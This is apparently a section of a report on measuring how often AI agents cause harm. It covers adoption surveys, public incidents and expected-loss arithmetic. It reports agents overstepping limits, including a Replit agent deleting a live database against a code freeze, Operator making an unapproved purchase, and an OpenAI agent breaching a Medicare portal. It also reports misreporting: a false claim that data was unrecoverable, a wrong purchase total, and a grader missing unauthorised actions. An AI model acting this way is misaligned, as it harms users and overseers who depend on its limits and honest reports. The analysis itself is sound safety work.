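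"Never" is too strong a word for such a survey's results, since some of the other 29 trials were presumably still under way. ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid* reports that 46% of proofs of concept had reached production in Lenovo's next survey, up from 12% a year earlier, and that IDC called the change an improvement. A change in the questions or the respondents may explain part of such a steep rise.

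Other surveys give figures between these two. IDC's *Time for the AI Pivot* (2025) reports that companies ran about 37 pilots on average and moved about five of them (14%) to production. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, double the previous year's share. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects had risen from 17% to 42%. By early 2026, about two-thirds of organisations were using AI in production, though few used it widely, according to IDC's *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026).

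### Why a cancelled project isn't a failed run

A survey that counts cancelled projects as failures doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 10,000 requests and finds 50 wrong refunds, a failure rate of 0.5%. It then cancels the project because the software costs more than the employees it would replace, so the survey counts a failure. Another shop's agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, ten times the first agent's rate, but the shop keeps it because an employee approves each payment and still saves time. The survey counts that project as a success.

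A high rate of cancelled trials can be healthy, because companies run trials to find out which ideas are worth pursuing. A company that tests ten inexpensive ideas and keeps the best one has a 90% failure rate if every cancelled trial counts as a failure. Unreliable agents cause some cancellations, but we can't tell how many from these surveys.

Writers often change what the figures mean when they repeat them. Chaney's introduction states that nearly 95% of AI pilots fail to reach production, but NANDA's number was about productivity and profit. *AI Agent Failure Rate*, an article from Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring agents, says that agents fail "between 70% and 95% of the time" in real-world settings. The lower figure comes from a Carnegie Mellon test of office tasks and does measure failed attempts, but the upper one is NANDA's figure for pilots. The article also says that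 88% of agents that work in demonstrations fail when companies deploy them in real workflows. If that is the IDC figure, which seems likely because the number matches, the article has changed its meaning, because IDC's figure counts trials that never reached production.

Surveys about agents that did reach customers can be similarly confusing if they count companies instead of runs. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI features before release said at least one feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. This is good evidence that testing misses problems, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail. If each request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a failure, a company whose agent handled 100,000 requests a year would have a 63% chance of at least one.

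## What damage have agents done when no one checked their actions?

The best evidence of how much harm an unchecked agent can do is a handful of incidents from 2025 and 2026 whose details became public. Counts of cancelled projects don't measure this harm. Some of the incidents involve errors, where the agent attempts the task but gets it wrong, such as refunding $51 when the customer should get $60. Others involve overreach, where the agent does something it wasn't permitted to do, such as issuing a refund when the customer only asked how refunds work.

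### A deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article that describes the job as a front end for a database of business contacts. After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to stop changing the code, but it deleted the contents of the live database. SaaStr, which Lemkin founded as a community for software companies, put the loss at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles.

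Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so the warnings worked only if the model followed them. Replit also used the same database for development and for the live app, so the agent could reach the real records while working on the code.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. This was false, and Lemkin restored it by hand (Fortune, 2025). In the end he seems to have lost mostly time, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data. News reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is true.

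Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development and live databases automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live records even if the agent ignores an instruction, as long as the agent has no access to the live database.

### An unapproved purchase

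In 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler had logged it in to grocery services that had credit cards saved. In the column, which the NZ Herald republished, Fowler says he walked away from the computer and then got an alert from his credit card company about a purchase on the delivery service Instacart.

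The AI agent Operator bought eggs for $13.19, more than twice the price of a carton it had already found at another shop, though that shop had a $20 minimum order. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. Operator didn't do so here, and OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and promised stricter confirmation requirements. The safeguard seems to have depended at least partly on the model identifying when approval was needed, since OpenAI was investigating why it "occasionally" sent no confirmation. A browser without access to the saved cards would have prevented the purchase however the model behaved.

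Operator made errors when it chose expensive eggs and got the total wrong. Buying eggs at all was overreach, and would have been even if it had found the cheapest eggs in the city.

### A shop run by an agent

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It gave away some items and let people talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, the agent said it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

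The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after the agent bought metal cubes, which it then sold for less than it had paid. In most of these mistakes, the agent was trying to run a profitable shop and had permission to set the prices. It also lacked some basic tools. Anthropic thought better instructions and software, such as a system for keeping track of customers, would prevent many of the mistakes.

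*Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Anthropic ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Several changes overlapped, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, but Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes.

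A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It used the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

Employees still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The shopkeeper also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic had kept one firm limit in place by giving the agent no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

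The losses in both phases were small, and many of the customers were trying to trick the agent. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer such attempts, but it might have nobody watching the conversations.

### A breach of a government data portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, it gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

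Nobody stopped the run. OpenAI later reviewed earlier runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency didn't see the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another week.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The known consequences are a forensic investigation, a government taskforce and a review by several agencies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

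By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Some of the agents exceeded their permissions. In one case, the automatic grader assessing an agent's work didn't consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

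These cases come mostly from development and testing, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary refund workflow. They are better evidence about how hard harmful actions are to detect, because even a leading AI developer took months to find them in its own records.

### Why better accuracy doesn't cure overreach

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors. A shopkeeper agent that always checked the purchase price, for instance, would stop selling metal cubes at a loss. But accuracy on a task is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its permissions, especially if the test grades only the result.

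Greater ability can make overreach more likely. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. This persistence helps an agent get past a broken web page or a failed search, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a limit the operator set on purpose.

On the office benchmarks, though, the strongest models caused fewer unwanted side effects than weaker ones. Some overreach also comes from misunderstood instructions, so a model that reads them more accurately should overreach less. For example, Operator may have bought the eggs because it took "find" to mean "order".

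METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. That score makes sense for research into why models misbehave. A company will find it easier to check whether an agent did anything it had no permission to do, because software can often tell this from the records without anyone judging what the agent knew. The company can also remove permissions the task doesn't need, which limits the damage from both errors and overreach.

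### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The number of published incidents depends on much more than how often agents fail. If agents complete N runs, a share f of them cause harm, and somebody notices and reports a share r of the harmful ones, the number of published incidents is

R = N × f × r

Only the number of reported incidents is public, so nobody can work out the failure rate. Suppose newspapers report ten harmful purchases by shopping agents. The failure rate could be one in 1,000, if the agents completed a million runs and 1% of harmful purchases became public, or one in five million, if they completed 100 million runs and half became public.

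The share of failures that becomes public is probably small and certainly unrepresentative. The $31.43 purchase, *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, became known because the customer was a newspaper columnist. Lemkin described the deleted database to a large audience on social media. A shopper with no such audience might have complained to customer service or never noticed. Striking failures also get more attention than dull ones, so a shop that often overpays by small amounts is unlikely to make the news.

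Silent failures go uncounted until somebody finds them. The Medicare agency learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it in a review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. The 19 published cases don't give a meaningful failure rate, because the review could have missed cases, many of the runs may have had no means of causing harm, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

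### What a failure rate would require

To calculate how often agents cause harm, a company would need a fixed definition of a harmful run and a count of all runs in which the agent had the permissions to cause that harm. It would also have to check every run or a random sample, whether or not anyone had complained.

Code can easily measure how often some kinds of harm occur. For example, a shop could count every refund with no matching request and divide by the number of requests. Other kinds of harm require a person to review the runs. By the 3/n rule, the reviewer would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen runs and find no harm to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 runs is harmful. At five minutes per run, that would take 2,500 hours.

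Incident reports required by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act wouldn't show how often unchecked agents cause damage. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted contacts database or an unwanted grocery order wouldn't normally count. Both laws also apply to model developers, so a shop that uses an agent doesn't have to report the agent's wrong refunds.

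Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents. He favoured expanding those laws over relying on voluntary disclosure. Broader laws would produce more reports, but calculating a rate of harm would still require developers to state how many runs the reports came from and how they had searched for harm.

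Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends a reporting system like the one US aviation uses, in which people submit anonymous reports in a standard form. This would help companies learn from each other's failures, but it wouldn't measure how common the failures are, because people choose what to report. Aviation can calculate accident rates because it also tracks flights and flying hours.

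### When a rare error costs more than common ones

Even a reliable failure rate can mislead if it treats all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues note that safety-critical industries assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, since a part that seldom fails may still be unacceptable if its failures are catastrophic. A company can combine the two in an expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its cost, added up over all kinds:

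expected loss per run = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose a shop is choosing between two refund agents. Agent A fails on 5% of requests, but each failure only leaves the refund unpaid and passes the case to an employee, which costs the shop $2. Agent B fails on one request in 10,000, but each failure permanently deletes order records, which costs the shop $20,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
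| Failure rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Cost of each failure | $2 | $20,000 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 requests | 500 | 1 |
| Expected loss in 10,000 requests | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per request | $0.10 | $2.00 |

Agent B fails 500 times less often but costs the shop 20 times as much. It would be cheaper only if each of its failures cost less than $1,000.

An ordinary test would lead the shop to choose the wrong agent. In 300 trial runs, Agent A would fail about 15 times, while Agent B would have a 97% chance of not failing. Agent B could also work for months without a problem, since at 200 refunds a day it has a 37% chance of deleting nothing in its first 50 days. The shop would need about 600,000 test runs without a deletion to show that Agent B's expected loss is below Agent A's.

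Expected loss can also understate the danger, because a small shop might survive 500 failures at $2 each but not a single loss of $20,000. Reducing the cost of the rare failure is usually easier than proving that it almost never happens. If the shop kept separate backups that cut the cost of a deletion to $500, Agent B's expected loss would fall to $0.05 per request, half of Agent A's, even if it deleted records just as often.
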